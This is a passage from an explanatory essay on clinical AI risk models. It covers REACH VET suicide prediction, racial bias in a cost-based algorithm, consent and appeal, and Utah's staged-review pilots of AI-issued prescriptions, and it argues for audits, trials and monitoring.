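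The figures look better when researchers count suicide attempts as well as deaths and study a group at higher risk. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* did both, for veterans involved with the legal system. Of the veterans the model flagged, 11.7% attempted or died by suicide, and the model missed 55.1% of all who did. Retraining it on this group did not significantly improve these figures, which became 12.4% and 52.7%.

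Asking people directly also misses many cases. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts. This is a reason to look for other signs, including in clinical notes, but a weak signal still doesn't justify a drastic response.

### Being at risk and being helped

The phone call's 1% threshold in the example holds only if the call always works. If the call prevents one in ten attempts, the average benefit falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises to 1 / 10.9, or about 9%. The average flagged person, whose risk is 5.7%, is then below the threshold, although neither the model nor its explanation has changed.

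The people at highest risk may not be the ones a programme helps most. Suppose a suicide prevention programme has one place left. Patient A has a 20% risk of a suicide attempt, which the programme would reduce to 19%, perhaps because A already gets intensive treatment. Patient B has an 8% risk, which it would reduce to 4%. A risk model ranks A first, but offering the programme to 100 patients like A would prevent one attempt, while offering it to 100 patients like B would prevent four.

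Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems usually avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This assumption turns a difficult question about cause and effect into an easier one about prediction. It may be correct for a particular programme, but the health system has to test it.

An essay from Think Global Health argues that explanations help clinicians choose an action. For example, a clinician who learns that a recent medication change raised a patient's suicide-risk score might adjust the medication. The explanation could be a useful reason to review the change. But the patient's doctor may have changed the drug because the patient was already getting worse, in which case changing it back could do harm. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data also shows why a predictor should not be treated as a cause.

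The evidence on REACH VET is mixed. McCarthy found that after the programme began, flagged patients completed more appointments, made more safety plans and had fewer recorded suicide attempts than expected. Neither that study nor a follow-up analysis in 2025 found a significant difference in deaths from suicide or other causes. McCarthy's study was not randomised. It compared changes among flagged patients with changes among similarly high-risk patients from before the programme, so something else may explain part of the improvement. The programme may still prevent some deaths, since suicide is rare even in this group and a modest effect would be hard to detect.

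### Consent, appeal and responsibility

A decision can also be unjustified because of how a clinic reached it. Someone who writes to a mental health chatbot may not expect the company to estimate their depression score from the conversation or pass it on. They can learn how the estimate works if the company publishes the formula, but they also need to know beforehand that the company will make it, who will see it and what may follow, and they need to be able to refuse without losing their care.

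The people at greatest risk may be the most likely to refuse, which can justify acting without consent in an emergency. But a 5.7% chance of an attempt within a year is weak grounds for overriding a refusal.

Appeals and a right to an explanation mostly help people who know that somebody has made a decision about them. A person who gets an unwanted call can complain, but in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a sick Black patient just below the automatic cut-off might never have heard of the programme. A fair process would also let patients and their doctors request a place in the programme directly, whatever the patient's score.

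Responsibility has become a practical issue in Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing an AI that renews existing prescriptions. In later phases, the AI will decide by itself, but the prescription will still carry the name of a Doctronic physician. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a statement that the company has accepted liability for itself and its physicians. This gives an injured patient somebody to sue, although it is odd to name a physician who may not have seen the prescription as its prescriber. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not yet resolved the legal questions, mostly because nobody has brought them a case.

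The same pilot led to a dispute about who should have a say. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. The board's complaint would have had some merit even if the AI had never made a mistake.

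### Would anyone notice these faults without transparency?

Defenders of transparency can reply that the public knows about these faults only because somebody could inspect the models. Nobody could have objected to the 1.159 in the kidney equation without seeing it, and the list of variables let journalists report what REACH VET left out. Think Global Health adds that interpretable methods let developers examine how race, income or postcode affects a prediction, and calls interpretability an "ethical imperative".

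The reply is right that outsiders need information, but they often need something other than a readable formula. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial gap by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. This required scores and health records, and it would have worked on any black box. To explain the gap, they also had to know that the program predicted cost. They warn that without access to an algorithm's data, target and method, researchers can only guess at the cause of such a gap. This is a strong reason to make companies disclose the target, which they could do in one sentence.

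Outsiders knew which variables REACH VET used but did not have its results. The VA told the Fuller Project that it would share data on flagged veterans only after a formal freedom of information request. The journalists could therefore report that sexual trauma was missing from the model, but not how many women at risk it had failed to flag. A table of missed cases for men and women would have been better evidence of unfairness than the list of 61 variables.

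Readable weights make some faults much quicker to find and give critics something specific to object to, but they don't give critics the power to get a model changed. The kidney equation's race term stayed in use for 12 years even though it was public, and the VA changed its model after press coverage and pressure from Congress.

### Safeguards that also work for black boxes

A company can check for a gap like the one in the cost program before selling its product. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer hopes that developers will run basic audits like this before a product "touches a real patient". The audit should compare the score with a separate measure of what the program is for. The cost program would have passed an audit that compared its predicted costs only with actual costs.

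A prospective trial tests the tool, the cut-off and the action together on future patients. For the invented screening service, researchers could randomly assign flagged people to the phone call or usual care and count attempts in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attempt rate from 5.7% to 4.3%, they would need about 3,800 people in each group. One round of screening 100,000 people flags only 5,275, so several services would have to take part. A trial with deaths as the outcome would have to be far larger. Prospective trials are expensive, but they measure the outcome that matters to patients, and researchers can run them without understanding the model.

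Monitoring continues after the trial, but its results can be misleading when the programme works. If the calls prevent 100 of the 300 attempts, those 100 people look like false alarms, and the share of correct flags falls from 5.7% to 3.8%. An analyst who looked only at that share might conclude that the tool had got worse, and a model retrained on the new data could learn to rate people who respond well to calls as low risk. The service can limit this problem by recording who got which help and, where it is ethical, keeping a comparison group.

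Staged human review limits the damage while evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

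| Stage | Who decides | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | The AI proposes and a physician approves | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, 500 patients | The AI | Daily, after the prescription |
| Last stage | The AI | Weekly, on a sample |

The design also limits what can go wrong, because the AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Patients and reviewers don't need to know how it interprets a photograph of a face. An unsuitable cream usually does little harm, so H in the formula is small. The same stages would be much less reassuring for antidepressants.

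The early stages can't rule out rare harm. Even if physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 600 patients, the true rate of dangerous prescriptions could still be as high as about 0.5%. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but agreement is only an indirect measure of whether patients get better. The agreement rate may also be too high if the clinicians saw the AI's choice before making their own.

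The stages are a safeguard only if bad results stop the expansion. In the Doctronic pilot, the state requires consistent safety in each phase before the next one begins, receives monthly reports and can cancel the agreement. The AI must pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for human review at any time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that in designs of this kind human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true and deliberate, because having a physician check every prescription indefinitely would save little time. Whether sampling is enough depends on how common and how serious the errors are. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, a weekly sample of 20 would include a harmful one only about one week in ten.

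Legal approval is a separate matter. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA permission.

Before a suicide-screening service could rely on staged review, it would also need a way to find the 200 people the tool missed. Physicians who check only flagged people never see them. A random sample of 500 unflagged people would include about one of them, and the reviewer might miss that person too. The service would have to learn about most missed cases from later hospital and death records.
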